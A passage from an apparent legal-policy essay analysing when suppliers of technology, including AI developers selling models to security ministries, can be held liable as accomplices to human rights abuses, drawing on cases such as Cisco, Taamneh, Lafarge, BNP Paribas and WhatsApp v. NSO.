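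Suppliers briefly had a better defence. In early 2013 the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia acquitted Momčilo Perišić, who had led the Yugoslav army, on the ground that an accomplice's help must be "specifically directed" at the crimes. Under that rule, the maker of a general-purpose tool would rarely be an accomplice. But the Sierra Leone court rejected the rule within months, and the Yugoslavia tribunal abandoned it the next year.

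### Knowledge or purpose

Authorities disagree much more about the helper's state of mind. Some require only that the helper know the help will assist a crime, while others require that the helper act for the purpose of assisting it.

Most international tribunals have used the knowledge test. A helper meets it by being aware of a substantial likelihood that a crime will follow, even without knowing exactly which crime. When abuses are common knowledge, judges may infer that the helper knew about them. The test still protects some suppliers. A Nuremberg tribunal acquitted managers of IG Farben, the German chemical company, over the sale of poison gas because the evidence did not show that they knew what the SS was using it for.

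The purpose test comes mainly from the Rome Statute, the 1998 treaty that created the International Criminal Court. Article 25(3)(c) applies to someone who assists a crime "for the purpose of facilitating" it. An American appeals court, the Second Circuit, adopted this test for civil suits in *Presbyterian Church of Sudan v. Talisman Energy* (2009). Talisman was a Canadian company with a stake in oil fields in southern Sudan, where the government was attacking civilians and driving them off their land. The plaintiffs said the company had helped by building roads, improving airstrips that the army used, and paying royalties. The court held that knowing about the attacks was not enough to make Talisman liable, and it ruled for the company because the plaintiffs had no adequate evidence that it wanted the attacks to happen.

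*Talisman* shows why some judges are wary of the knowledge test. Almost any company that builds roads, runs a phone network or pays taxes under an abusive government knows it is strengthening that government. If knowledge is enough, the only safe choice may be to leave, even if ordinary people need the roads. But most suppliers want to make money and don't care much how buyers use what they sell. A strict purpose test would excuse nearly all of them, perhaps including Tesch, who could have said he only wanted to sell gas.

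The Second Circuit chose the purpose test partly out of caution. Under every source of international law, someone who helps on purpose is liable, so the test represents what all states accept. Berzon replied that the Rome Statute expressly leaves the rest of international law unaffected. She also cited David Scheffer, who led the US negotiators and later described the wording as a compromise. The meaning of "purpose" is also unsettled. Elsewhere, the treaty says a person intends a consequence if they know it "will occur in the ordinary course of events". If purpose has that meaning, the two tests differ little.

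Berzon's reading fits the tribunals' decisions better, but the choice of test can decide a case. Black South Africans sued IBM for supplying the apartheid government with computers and software that it used to strip them of their citizenship. In 2009 a trial judge let the claim go ahead, noting that the government had allegedly used IBM's equipment to produce the records it needed to do this. The Second Circuit ended the case in 2015 because the plaintiffs had not plausibly alleged that IBM acted with the purpose of taking away anyone's citizenship.

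### Cisco and the Golden Shield

The most important case about surveillance technology is the Falun Gong lawsuit against Cisco, the Californian maker of networking equipment. Thirteen Chinese nationals and one American sued in 2011. According to their complaint, the Chinese Communist Party began a violent campaign against Falun Gong in 1999, when the movement had an estimated 70 to 100 million followers. The party wanted a national system, the Golden Shield, to find believers through their internet use and keep files on them. Chinese engineers could not yet build it, so the party turned to Western companies.

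The plaintiffs said that Cisco pursued the work eagerly. Its chief executive met China's president to discuss the project, and its brochures at trade shows advertised its services as useful for the *douzheng* of Falun Gong, the party's word for a campaign of persecution. Cisco won several contracts, and its engineers in California allegedly did much more than supply standard equipment:

- They analysed how Falun Gong members behaved online and built a library of "signatures" for identifying them.
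- They linked databases so that national, provincial and city police could share profiles of believers, including their families and contacts.
- They added new signatures in regular software upgrades.
- Cisco trained the police and agents of Office 610, the party body set up to persecute Falun Gong.

The plaintiffs said the police used this system to find them and then tortured them. Interrogators allegedly used information from the files, in one case to threaten a prisoner's wife. The plaintiffs also described evidence that Cisco knew. An internal presentation listed *douzheng* among the project's main purposes, shareholders proposed resolutions about abuses in seven years between 2002 and 2010, and consultants sent the company regular news summaries that mentioned torture. Cisco has denied customising its products for repression.

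The plaintiffs relied on two American laws. The Alien Tort Statute of 1789 lets federal courts hear foreigners' claims for violations of international law. The Torture Victim Protection Act of 1991 lets a victim sue an individual who "subjects" them to torture, and the American plaintiff used it against two Cisco executives.

A trial judge dismissed the case in 2014, before either side had presented evidence. In July 2023 the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, revived the claims against Cisco under the older statute and the torture claim against the executives. At that stage the judges had to assume the allegations were true. Berzon, writing for the majority, found that the alleged help had a substantial effect because the police could not have identified the plaintiffs without the Golden Shield, and China had no comparable technology. The system's use in ordinary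 policing did not reduce the alleged help with persecution.

Berzon applied the knowledge test to Cisco's state of mind and found the company's alleged documents and the wide press coverage sufficient. She added that the claims would probably have passed a purpose test too, since Cisco had allegedly tailored its work to the party's aims to win the contracts. Enough of the work had happened in California for American law to apply. Judge Morgan Christen agreed about the torture claim against the executives and called the majority's analysis of complicity careful, but would have dismissed the other claims because of the risk to relations with China.

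### What the Supreme Court decided

On June 23, 2026, the Supreme Court reversed that ruling in *Cisco Systems, Inc. v. Doe* (US Supreme Court, 2026), with a separate holding for each of the two statutes.

The justices held, by six votes to three, that judges may not create new rights to sue under the Alien Tort Statute. In *Sosa v. Alvarez-Machain* (2004), the Court had said that the statute itself creates no such rights but that judges could recognise a few, with great caution. Justice Amy Coney Barrett, writing for the majority, reasoned that under the Constitution, Congress decides who can sue for what. She added that these cases tend to affect foreign policy, even when the defendant is American, because a court has to examine what a foreign government did. She still allowed suits for three wrongs that lawyers recognised in 1789: piracy, offences against ambassadors, and violations of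 safe conduct. She concluded that because courts cannot create a right to sue for torture or forced labour, they cannot hold anyone liable under the statute for helping with them.

The Court also held, by eight votes to one, that the torture statute does not cover aiding and abetting. Barrett reasoned that to "subject" someone to torture is to cause them to undergo it, and that a person can help a torturer without doing that. Justices Ketanji Brown Jackson and Elena Kagan agreed with the result, but not with the suggestion that Congress has to use the words "aid and abet". Justice Sonia Sotomayor dissented on this point, arguing that a company that equips a torture chamber does subject people to torture.

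Jackson and Kagan joined Sotomayor's dissent on the Alien Tort Statute. Sotomayor argued that the Congress of 1789 expected judges to hear claims like these without further legislation. She cited legal opinions from 1792 in which Thomas Jefferson and the attorney general, Edmund Randolph, said that federal courts could hear suits against Americans who had abducted slaves from Spanish and French territory. Such abductions were not among the three wrongs on Barrett's list. Sotomayor also accused the majority of overruling *Sosa* without admitting it.

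The majority ruled on who may create a right to sue, not on whether Cisco had done anything wrong. No court tested the plaintiffs' evidence or Cisco's denials, and the majority did not consider whether the alleged help was substantial or what the company knew. According to Sotomayor, Cisco did not dispute before the Supreme Court that international law forbids aiding and abetting torture. The decision therefore leaves the elements of complicity in international law unchanged but removes the main way to enforce them against companies in American federal courts.

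*U.S. Supreme Court Deals Final Blow to Corporate Human Rights Accountability* (Cope 2026) describes how the Court slowly weakened the Alien Tort Statute over two decades. *Supreme Court Closes the Door on the Alien Tort Statute* (Dodge 2026) also sees the end of a whole range of human rights litigation, though *Seeking Justice the Day After SCOTUS Killed the Alien Tort Statute* (Hamilton 2026) points out that survivors still have other paths. Scheffer, who had joined a brief for the plaintiffs, gave his view in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Supreme Court's Cisco Ruling Clears the Way for U.S. Tech* (2026). A company deciding whether to sell technology that could aid repression now has less to fear from American judges, though that title goes a little too far if it suggests that the Court approved of such sales.

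The case also counts against some of the hopes people place in lawsuits. It lasted fifteen years without reaching trial, and the plaintiffs got no compensation, which is no better than they could have expected from a voluntary complaints process.

### Services open to everyone

Cisco allegedly built a custom product for one customer. Three years earlier, in *Twitter, Inc. v. Taamneh* (2023), the US Supreme Court had considered companies that offered everyone the same service. A gunman killed 39 people at an Istanbul nightclub in 2017 on behalf of the Islamic State (ISIS), and a victim's family sued Twitter, Facebook and Google under a law that applies to anyone who aids and abets certain terrorist attacks "by knowingly providing substantial assistance". The family alleged that the companies knew ISIS was using their platforms to recruit and raise money, and did too little to stop it.

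The justices unanimously ruled for the companies. They took their approach from *Halberstam v. Welch* (1983), in which a woman kept the accounts for her partner, a burglar, and helped sell what he stole. She was liable for a murder he committed during a break-in, although she hadn't known about it, because she had willingly helped with the burglaries and violence was a foreseeable result. The Court summarized this as "conscious, voluntary, and culpable participation" in someone else's wrong. Judges weigh knowledge and help together, so a plaintiff with weak evidence of one needs strong evidence of the other.

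The platforms had treated ISIS like their billions of other users, and their algorithms matched its videos to interested viewers just as they matched cooking videos. The family did not claim that ISIS had used the platforms to plan the attack. The Court compared the companies to phone and email providers, and found no general duty to cut off customers after learning that they were using a service illegally.

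But the justices said a company might be liable if it provided a routine service "in an unusual way", sold something especially dangerous, or deliberately promoted a terrorist group's content. They pointed to a drug distributor that had mailed a buyer far more morphine than normal.

In *Taamneh*, the Supreme Court interpreted a law about attacks by groups that the US government has designated as terrorist organisations, so the ruling would not affect most lawsuits over a ministry's actions. Its reasoning is broader, because the Court drew it from the general law on aiding and abetting. The emphasis also differs from that of the international cases. In *Taylor*, the judges looked mainly at how much the help mattered to the crimes. The Supreme Court in *Taamneh* criticised the lower court for focusing on how valuable the platforms were to ISIS instead of asking whether the companies had culpably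 joined in.

### What would make an AI developer an accomplice

A frontier developer could argue that it is in Twitter's position. It sells one model to millions of customers, and the model processes a ministry's phone records the same way as a shop's sales records. However, a social media platform mostly passes on what its users write, while a language model does part of the work. If it reads the posts, matches them to phones and ranks the people who wrote them, it has produced the list. The developer may also have a contract with the ministry and earn money from each request, which is a closer relationship than Twitter's with an anonymous account. No court has settled how much these differences matter, and a developer that never sees the requests can still truthfully say that it did not choose to help with this request.

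The older cases suggest three facts that would make that defence much weaker, the most important being customisation. Cisco's alleged library of signatures had little use except to find Falun Gong members, and people at the company had to think about how to find them in order to build it. A developer that trains a model on a police force's files of known activists would be in a similar position. Removing a model's refusals is a less clear case, but supplying a version that will rank protesters on request looks like a routine service provided in an unusual way.

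Knowledge of a particular abuse counts against a supplier in court, just as it does under the UN principles. The shareholders warned Cisco about the persecution that its equipment allegedly made possible. Press coverage can replace a specific warning if it is extensive enough, as Berzon thought it was for Falun Gong.

A company's conduct after a warning also matters. A company that sold a machine ten years ago may have no further part in what the buyer does with it, but Cisco allegedly kept maintaining and improving the Golden Shield as reports of torture accumulated. A hosted model needs even more continuing support, because its operator carries out each new request. If the developer knows what the service is being used for, can stop it and lets it continue, its conduct is hard to describe as a mere failure to act. The developer could still cite *Taamneh* in its defense, because the companies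 in that case also kept their services running. But they had a much weaker connection to the attack than a developer would have to arrests based on its model's output.

### The ministry in court

The ministry's detainees would first have to show that the wrong done to them was serious enough. Ranking protesters violates their privacy, but the international cases on complicity concern torture, killings and similar crimes. In *Sosa*, the Supreme Court refused to let a man sue under the Alien Tort Statute over an illegal detention of less than a day. Passers-by whom the police released the next morning would probably have to rely on a country's ordinary law on wrongful imprisonment or privacy, if it applied at all.

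Suppose instead that the police held people for months without charge and tortured some of them. The table shows how a court that could hear the case would probably decide different versions of it.

| What the developer did | If knowledge is enough | If purpose is required | On *Taamneh*'s reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sold the standard model and learned of the list from the newspaper | Probably not liable | Not liable | Not liable |
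| Kept supplying after a human rights group sent it names and a page of the list | Probably liable for later abuse | Probably not liable | Uncertain |
| Trained the model to match posts to phones, knowing that the police tortured protesters | Liable | Uncertain | Probably liable |
| Advertised the model to the ministry as a way to crush the protests | Liable | Probably liable | Liable |

In the original example, the developer's failure to look for reports of earlier arrests may be enough for a contribution under the UN principles. It is usually not enough for complicity, which requires actual awareness. The exception is wilful blindness, when someone strongly suspects the truth and deliberately avoids confirming it. A sales manager who told the staff not to ask what "document analysis" meant would risk being found complicit, though one who never thought about it probably would not.

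Liability for knowing help might discourage some of the due diligence that would protect people earlier. A developer that investigates its government clients will sometimes find abuse, and it will then have the knowledge that makes it liable if it carries on, so a careless competitor will be safer. Legislators could reduce this problem by requiring suppliers to security agencies to make reasonable checks, and by giving a defence to those that made them and acted on what they found.

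The cloud provider might be a better target than the developer. It ran the model and held the prompts, so it could have checked a complaint about the list almost at once. Access to the evidence doesn't prove that anyone read it, but a provider whose staff had seen the list and left the account open would find it very hard to compare itself to a phone company.

### The case against liability

The foreign policy objection is that a court can't decide whether a company helped a government commit crimes without deciding whether the government committed them. In her partial dissent, Christen warned that holding Cisco liable would require finding that China's ruling party and its security ministry had violated international law. Patrick Bumatay, who wrote for six Ninth Circuit judges when the court declined to rehear the case in 2024, went further. According to the Daily Journal's *7 dissents as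 9th Circuit revives case*, he thought his colleagues had turned a law meant to promote harmony "into a sword to punish foreign nations". Unlike diplomats, who can choose when to criticise a foreign government and what to ask for in return, a judge has to rule on whichever case a victim brings.

Sotomayor replied that judges could consider this risk in each case. The US government had already condemned the persecution of Falun Gong and sanctioned Chinese officials over human rights abuses, so a suit against an American company would add little diplomatic risk. China had objected to an earlier suit against its own officials, but had filed nothing in this one. Some governments have even supported such suits, as the Philippines did with one over abuses under its former dictator Ferdinand Marcos. This is a good argument against banning every suit, but it is weaker in Cisco's case, because the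 US government sided with the company in the Supreme Court. The objection would also matter much less if Congress passed a law letting victims sue suppliers, because the elected branches would then have accepted the risk.

Companies and their lawyers worry more about overdeterrence, where fear of being sued stops firms from doing useful, legal business. Livshiz, Harkness and colleagues, in *Supreme Court All But Ends Corporate Liability for Aiding-and-Abetting Human Rights Abuses*, complain that these suits are expensive to defend and can last for years whatever their merits. A company might pay to settle a weak case, or stop selling to every ministry in a poor country, including those that run hospitals. The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), which filed a brief in support of Cisco, emphasises that US export rules allowed the company's sales to Chinese police. On this argument, the law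 should not later treat a firm that followed the rules as an accomplice.

The export argument is the weaker part. The rules that Cisco cited restrict crime control equipment such as batons and shields. As Berzon pointed out, they don't cover networking technology, so they can hardly show that officials considered and approved the Golden Shield. Permission to sell a product is also little evidence of permission to design it to find members of a religion.

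The cost of lawsuits is a more serious concern, though past filings don't suggest there would be many. A study that Sotomayor cites counted only about 300 suits under the Alien Tort Statute by 2022, more than two centuries after Congress passed it, and 52 of them succeeded. The count can't include sales that companies gave up for fear of being sued. Some of those sales would have done harm, and liability is meant to prevent them. To protect ordinary business, a law could require proof that the supplier customised its product or received a specific warning, so that judges could dismiss weak claims early.

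Another objection is that a general tool is too remote from the abuse. In *Taamneh*, the justices worried that ordinary merchants could become liable for any misuse of their goods. A frontier model can write a poem or sort invoices, and analysts, commanders and police officers all make their own decisions between its release and an arrest. This is a convincing reason not to hold the developer liable in the original ministry example. It is much less convincing once the developer has adapted the model to the task, because the developer is then no longer supplying only a general tool.

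A developer could also argue that its help made no difference, since the ministry could have done the same work with an open-weight model. Berzon treated China's lack of alternatives as evidence that Cisco's alleged help was significant, so the wide supply of capable models today favours developers. But Tesch could not have escaped conviction by showing that another firm would have sold the SS the gas. If the ministry used this developer's model to choose whom to detain, the developer still helped, though the availability of other models may reduce its share of the blame.

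## Which courts can hold a supplier liable

After the Cisco decision, most foreign victims of torture can no longer sue under one American statute, but other routes remain. Since October 2025, a New York jury has found a bank liable for helping Sudan's government violate human rights, and a Paris court has convicted a cement company of financing terrorism. Surveillance companies have been harder to hold liable. The clearest defeat for one of them came in a suit by another technology company, which kept the damages. The table lists a leading case for each route.

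| Case | Legal basis | Time from first filing | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amesys and Nexa, France | Complicity in torture | About 10 years to charges | Executives charged in 2021 |
| Lafarge, France | Financing terrorism and breaking sanctions | Nearly 10 years to a verdict | Prison terms, and fines that go to the state; under appeal |
| BNP Paribas, New York | Swiss law on complicity | 9 years to a verdict | Almost $21 million for three plaintiffs; under appeal |
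| Nevsun, Canada | International law and ordinary civil wrongs | Under 6 years to a settlement | Confidential payment |
| WhatsApp v. NSO, California | Hacking laws and breach of contract | 5 years to a liability ruling | $4.4 million for WhatsApp; under appeal |

### Prosecutions in France

The case closest to the ministry example concerns Amesys, a French company that sold surveillance equipment to Muammar Gaddafi's government in Libya. Officials allegedly intercepted private internet communications with it, identified Gaddafi's opponents and tortured them. According to the Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Amesys lawsuit (re Libya)*, two human rights groups, FIDH and LDH, filed a criminal complaint in Paris in October 2011. Amesys confirmed it had an agreement with Libya but said its equipment could not monitor telephone lines, which does not address the alleged interception of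 internet communications.

Some of the evidence was found only because the regime fell. When rebels took Tripoli in August 2011, reporters from The Wall Street Journal found manuals with the Amesys logo in an internet monitoring centre. Victims of a government that stays in power rarely get such evidence. A hosted AI model could leave better evidence, but only if someone keeps the prompts, which would show what the officials asked for.

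The business continued as Nexa Technologies. According to FIDH's *Surveillance and torture in Egypt and Libya*, the two groups filed another complaint in November 2017, after the French weekly Télérama reported that the company had changed its name and shareholders in order to sell to Egypt's new government. In June 2021 investigating magistrates charged Philippe Vannier, who ran Amesys until 2010, with complicity in torture. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *French executives of Amesys and Nexa Technologies face torture charges* reports that they also charged three current and former Nexa executives with complicity in torture and enforced disappearances in Egypt. A French magistrate needs serious or consistent evidence to bring such charges, but suspects can ask an appeal court to annul them, and the charges are still far from a conviction.

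Lafarge, the cement company, was easier to prosecute because its payments could be traced. It paid armed groups in Syria about €5.5 million in 2013 and 2014 so that it could keep a plant running during the civil war (Kiefer and Lavite, *An unprecedented verdict*, 2026). The defendants argued that they had known nothing of the groups' terrorist activities, according to Justice Rapid Response's *French Cement-Maker Lafarge Found Guilty of Financing Terrorism in Syria*. The court did not believe them, and in April 2026 it convicted the company and eight people. It found that Bruno Lafont, the former chief executive, had "approved the principle of doing business with terrorist entities". JusticeInfo's *War and business* (2026) reports that Lafont was sentenced to six years in prison and jailed immediately.

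Former Syrian employees and two organisations brought the case almost a decade before the verdict, which was the first of its kind against a French company (Bradic, *French Cement Giant Lafarge Convicted of Financing Terrorism in Syria*, 2026). Lafarge was fined about €5.7 million, a small sum for a multinational and much less than the roughly $778 million it paid the United States after pleading guilty there in 2022. The prison terms probably worry executives more than the fines. The company and its eight co-defendants have appealed (Global Cement, *Lafarge to appeal conviction for financing terrorist groups in Syria*, 2026).

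In 2021, France's highest court considered a separate charge against Lafarge of complicity in crimes against humanity. It held that knowingly paying millions to an organisation with a purely criminal purpose could be complicity, even if the company only wanted to stay in business. That resembles the knowledge test of the international tribunals. But an interior ministry also does lawful work, such as issuing passports and investigating burglaries, so a prosecutor would have to show that a developer knew about particular abuses.

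A complaint by victims can start a French investigation, and magistrates can then seize documents that the victims could not get themselves, which partly makes up for the delay. However, French courts mostly have jurisdiction over cases involving French companies, French victims or suspects found in France, so this route matters more to Mistral, the French AI developer, than to OpenAI or Anthropic.

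### Suing under another country's law

The verdict against BNP Paribas, a French bank, is the most useful precedent for foreign victims who want compensation. In October 2025 a federal jury in New York found the bank liable for helping Sudan's government commit human rights violations between 1997 and 2011 by handling the government's transactions. The three successful plaintiffs were a sample from a much larger group (Hon 2026, *Kashef v. BNP Paribas*).

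The jury applied Swiss law, since the bank had run much of its Sudanese business from Geneva. Swiss law already gives victims a right to sue accomplices, so the American judge did not have to create one, which the Supreme Court has forbidden under the Alien Tort Statute. The Swiss standard also seems easier to meet. In 2021 the trial court let the case continue because the plaintiffs had alleged enough to show that the bank "knew or should have known" what it was helping with, according to Hausfeld's *Kashef v. BNP Paribas*, an account by the plaintiffs' lawyers. Under a standard like that, even the developer in the original ministry example could face liability, since it could have found the reports of earlier arrests if it had looked.

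BNP Paribas also argued that an American court may not judge the official acts of a foreign state. The Second Circuit rejected this argument, holding that genocide cannot count as an official act. A developer could still use the argument against the detainees, because ranking protesters under a national surveillance law looks much more like an official act than genocide does.

The bank had pleaded guilty in 2014 to violating American sanctions, which gave the plaintiffs an unusual advantage that few people suing an AI developer will have.

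The verdict may be overturned on appeal. BNP Paribas argues in *Sudan Litigation* (2025) that the trial court misread Swiss law and excluded evidence that Swiss and European law had authorised the transactions. This argument is close to the any-lawful-use view, except that it relies on the bank's regulators rather than the client's lawyers. The bank says the Swiss and American governments filed briefs supporting it. Several banking associations did too, and SIFMA's *Kashef v. BNP Paribas* (2026) shows that their lawyer is David Livshiz, who has complained about the cost of such suits. The appeal was still pending at the end of August, when ECCHR (2026), a legal group in Berlin, announced a brief for the plaintiffs. According to Bloomberg Law's *BNP Paribas Says It’s Appealing $21 Million Sudan Verdict* (2026), thousands of other victims are waiting for the result because the trial judge postponed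 their claims.

Canada offers a more direct route to liability. In *Nevsun Resources Ltd. v. Araya* (2020), three Eritreans said their government had conscripted them and forced them to work at a gold mine majority-owned by Nevsun, a Canadian company. They sued Nevsun in British Columbia in 2014 for ordinary wrongs such as battery, and also for slavery and forced labour as breaches of customary international law, the rules that states follow because they regard them as binding. Nevsun asked the courts to throw out the international claims. The Supreme Court of Canada refused by five votes to four. The majority reasoned that these rules are already part of Canadian law and that it was at least arguable that companies have to obey them.

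The parties settled that October on confidential terms, so no court decided what Nevsun knew or whether it was responsible. The ruling establishes only that such a claim can reach trial. A company is easier to blame for forced labour at its own mine than for what a customer does with its software. Still, a Canadian developer such as Cohere now faces more legal risk in its home courts over foreign abuses than Cisco does.

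### Why NSO could not borrow its clients' immunity

NSO Group, a private Israeli company, licenses spyware called Pegasus to governments. Pegasus can take over a phone without its owner touching anything. In October 2019 WhatsApp sued NSO in California for sending malicious code through WhatsApp's servers to about 1,400 phones.

NSO replied that it had acted for foreign governments and should share their immunity. It relied on an older, judge-made doctrine that protects foreign officials when they act for their state, and did not claim to be a state agency itself.

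In *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (Forrest, 2021), the Ninth Circuit rejected NSO's claim to immunity. It held that the Foreign Sovereign Immunities Act is the only source of immunity for companies and other organisations. The Act covers an organisation only if it is an organ of a foreign state or a state owns most of it. NSO met neither condition, and its customers' use of Pegasus for police work could not change that. The court added that even state-owned firms lose their immunity when they act commercially, so it would be odd for a private seller with weaker ties to a state to keep it. The State Department had never recommended immunity for a foreign private company.

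The reasoning should apply equally to an AI developer that sells to a foreign ministry. American companies may have another argument. In *Butters v. Vance International* (2000), the Fourth Circuit, which covers Virginia and Maryland, gave an American security firm working for Saudi Arabia the protection that American courts give U.S. government contractors. Forrest doubted that the decision still holds, but a developer sued in Virginia would surely cite it.

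### Why WhatsApp won and the people spied on mostly did not

Judge Phyllis Hamilton of the US District Court for the Northern District of California ruled for WhatsApp in *WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited* (December 2024). She found that NSO had broken federal and state hacking laws by exceeding its authorised access to WhatsApp's servers, and had breached WhatsApp's terms of service by reverse-engineering the app. Its intent was clear because it redesigned its Pegasus spyware to avoid detection after WhatsApp fixed the security hole. NSO said its clients had operated the spyware, but the federal law also covers anyone who conspires with the hacker.

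NSO also cited Israeli restrictions and would let only Israeli citizens in Israel see the source code it disclosed for the lawsuit. Judge Hamilton called this impracticable for a case in California. As a sanction, she treated it as established that NSO had deliberately used WhatsApp's California servers.

A jury awarded WhatsApp $444,719 for its costs and more than $167 million in punitive damages. Judge Hamilton cut the punitive damages to about $4 million, nine times the costs, so the final judgment was $4,447,190. She also banned NSO from targeting WhatsApp, but she excluded NSO's government customers from the ban because they were not parties to the case (*WhatsApp Inc. v. NSO Group Technologies Limited*, 2025). NSO has appealed, and the two sides were still filing arguments in August 2026, according to MLex's *NSO pushes to vacate fee award to WhatsApp in US spyware litigation* (2026).

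Enforcing the ban has been difficult. In 2026 a Meta engineer identified 23 new WhatsApp accounts that resembled earlier NSO tests, and WhatsApp asked Hamilton to hold NSO in contempt. She refused in October because the evidence was not clear and convincing. WhatsApp had withheld details of how it found the accounts because it feared they would help spyware companies avoid detection. Apple dropped its suit against NSO in 2024 over a similar concern (Smalley, 2026, *Judge denies WhatsApp’s bid to hold spyware maker in contempt*). An AI developer that caught a covert state user would face the same choice between proving its case and protecting its detection methods.

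People whose phones Pegasus infected have had much less success in court. The spyware infected the phones of staff at El Faro, a Salvadoran news outlet, at least 226 times, often just before the outlet published major investigations. They sued NSO in California in November 2022, asking the court to make it delete their data and name the client. One judge dismissed the case in 2024 as "entirely foreign". An appeals court revived it, but another judge dismissed it again on September 30, 2026. The journalists plan to appeal, according to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Court Dismisses Journalists’ Case Against Spyware Manufacturer NSO Group*. A court in Virginia also dismissed a suit by the widow of Jamal Khashoggi, the murdered Saudi journalist, partly because she had not adequately shown that she was in Virginia when the attacks happened.

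Hamilton thought these cases differed from WhatsApp's mainly in the plaintiffs' residence and citizenship. WhatsApp was an American company in the court's own district, and NSO's code had passed through WhatsApp's Californian servers 43 times. WhatsApp could also detect the attack, had a contract with NSO through its terms of service, and could afford five years of litigation. The legal injury was WhatsApp's own, because NSO undermined the privacy it sells, and the damages went to WhatsApp. Hamilton kept the targets' identities and occupations from the jury, so the jurors never considered what it means for a government to spy on a journalist.

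The ministry's detainees would have less trouble with location than the journalists did. Most frontier developers are based in California, so courts there can hear claims against them from people anywhere. A judge could still decide that the case belongs in the detainees' own country, but only if the courts there offer a real alternative. It would be harder to find a law that the developer broke. The ministry already held its phone records lawfully, and analysing them is not hacking. A social media company might sue if someone collected its users' posts in breach of its terms, but again the money would go to the company. The detainees would need something like the Swiss law in the BNP Paribas case, probably their own country's law on privacy or wrongful imprisonment.

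### When the client is the developer's own government

American developers face much less legal risk when they work for the US government. Prosecutors are unlikely to charge a supplier for helping another part of the same government. The federal hacking law under which NSO lost exempts lawfully authorised work by American police and intelligence agencies. Several other rules protect contractors from private suits.

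Under *Yearsley v. W.A. Ross Construction Co.* (1940), a contractor is not liable for doing what the government validly authorised it to do. The Supreme Court explained in *Campbell-Ewald Co. v. Gomez* (2016) that a contractor loses this protection if it breaks both federal law and the government's explicit instructions. A contract term that allows any lawful use could therefore help a developer in court, because a broad permission makes it harder to argue that the work went beyond the contract. But the government cannot authorise what the Constitution forbids, so the term would not protect the developer for every use.

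*Boyle v. United Technologies Corp.* (1988) protects suppliers of badly designed equipment if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the supplier disclosed the dangers it knew about and the government did not. A developer that sells its standard model might not meet the first condition. The disclosure condition gives the developer a good reason to tell an agency how often the model matches posts to the wrong phones.

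Secrecy may be an even bigger obstacle. In *Mohamed v. Jeppesen Dataplan* (2010), five men sued a Boeing subsidiary, alleging that it had planned the flights on which the CIA took them to be tortured. The company had no sovereign immunity, but the government intervened and claimed the state secrets privilege, which lets it keep evidence out of court if disclosure would endanger national security. The Ninth Circuit dismissed the whole case by six votes to five, before the company had answered the complaint. The majority thought any trial would risk exposing secrets, even if the men relied only on public evidence. A suit over classified use of an AI model could easily end the same way.

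Congress can also shield suppliers from lawsuits. After The New York Times revealed in 2005 that the National Security Agency was wiretapping without warrants, customers sued AT&T and other phone companies for helping. In 2006 a judge rejected a request to dismiss the AT&T case on secrecy grounds. Two years later Congress ordered courts to dismiss such suits if the attorney general certified that the company had been assured in writing that the programme was lawful and authorised by the president. The Ninth Circuit upheld the law, and the customers got nothing. The law let a supplier rely on the government's own opinion of what was legal, even though courts had never settled whether that opinion was right.

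Victims have occasionally won lawsuits against American contractors. In November 2024 a Virginia jury awarded $42 million to three Iraqis who had sued CACI, which supplied interrogators to the US Army, over abuse at the Abu Ghraib prison. The case took sixteen years. It relied on the Alien Tort Statute, and later victims of torture cannot bring the same kind of claim after the Cisco decision.

Liability is more plausible for unclassified police work. A city police department has no state secrets privilege, and *Yearsley* concerns work for the federal government. Someone wrongly arrested in Chicago because a model misread a record could sue the developer or integrator for negligence under Illinois law. They would still have to prove that the model made the mistake and that the mistake led to the arrest despite an officer's review. Foreigners could also sue over American surveillance in their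 own countries' courts, but those courts would have little power to make the Pentagon produce evidence.

### Complaints against AI and cloud companies

Privacy law has already limited what one AI company can sell to police. Clearview AI built a face recognition tool from billions of online photographs, and police forces became its main customers. In 2020 the American Civil Liberties Union sued it under an Illinois law that requires companies to get people's consent before collecting their faceprints. In a 2022 settlement, Clearview agreed not to sell to Illinois police for five years. The alleged violation was Clearview's own collection of faceprints, so the ACLU did not need to prove that any police force had abused the tool. A frontier developer might be liable in the same way if it trained a model on a ministry's files, but this would be much less likely if the ministry only entered the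 files into a standard model.

European data protection law could reach further, since it covers companies that process data for someone else and can protect people who live outside Europe. In December 2025 the Irish Council for Civil Liberties asked Ireland's regulator to investigate Microsoft for processing surveillance data on Palestinians for the Israeli military. Regulators can fine a company, order it to stop processing the data, and demand records that victims could not obtain. But the law does not cover European governments' national security work, so it would help less against a French or Polish ministry.

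A victim could also complain about an American developer to the OECD's National Contact Point in the United States, which would cost far less than a lawsuit. But that contact point is part of the State Department, so it would be awkward for it to judge a complaint about the Pentagon's use of a model.

### What would settle the question

The most important pending decision for foreign victims is the Second Circuit's ruling in the BNP Paribas case. If the judges agree that a company can be liable under foreign law for helping with abuses it should have known about, thousands more Sudanese claims can go forward, and developers will have a strong financial reason to investigate their government clients. If the judges accept that official permission for the transactions is a defence, any developer that followed export rules will be much safer. A narrower ruling on a point of Swiss law would leave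 both questions open.

The El Faro journalists' appeal should clarify whether an attack that uses American servers is enough to bring a foreign supplier before an American court. The answer could matter for foreign AI developers that rent American computing power.

The courts will not decide in either appeal whether a hosted model's analysis counts as the developer's own act or only the client's. A court could decide that only if a plaintiff could show that a particular model put them on a list, and if the cloud provider had kept the prompts. In the United States, a wrongful arrest by a city police force would be a better test case than any Pentagon action, because a judge could examine the prompts without first deciding whether they were state secrets.

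## What arms and spyware sales show about end-use monitoring

To win a case over the ministry's list, the detainees would have to show what the ministry did with the model. A developer needs the same information much earlier, because it can't enforce a usage policy without knowing how a state uses its product. Arms exporters have dealt with this problem for decades, and spyware companies for more than ten years. Both rely on end-use monitoring, which means checking, before or after a sale, who holds a product and what they use it for.

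The United States, the world's largest arms supplier, runs two end-use monitoring programmes. Blue Lantern covers weapons that American companies sell to foreign buyers under a State Department licence. Golden Sentry, which the Pentagon runs, covers weapons that the US government itself sells or gives to other governments.

### How Blue Lantern works

A company that wants to sell rifles to a foreign police force first applies for an export licence. For more sensitive equipment, the buyer also signs an end-user certificate, promising not to pass the goods on without American permission. The US mission to the United Nations calls the American form a "Non-transfer and Use Certificate" in *End-user Certification; Legal and Enforcement Measures* (2012).

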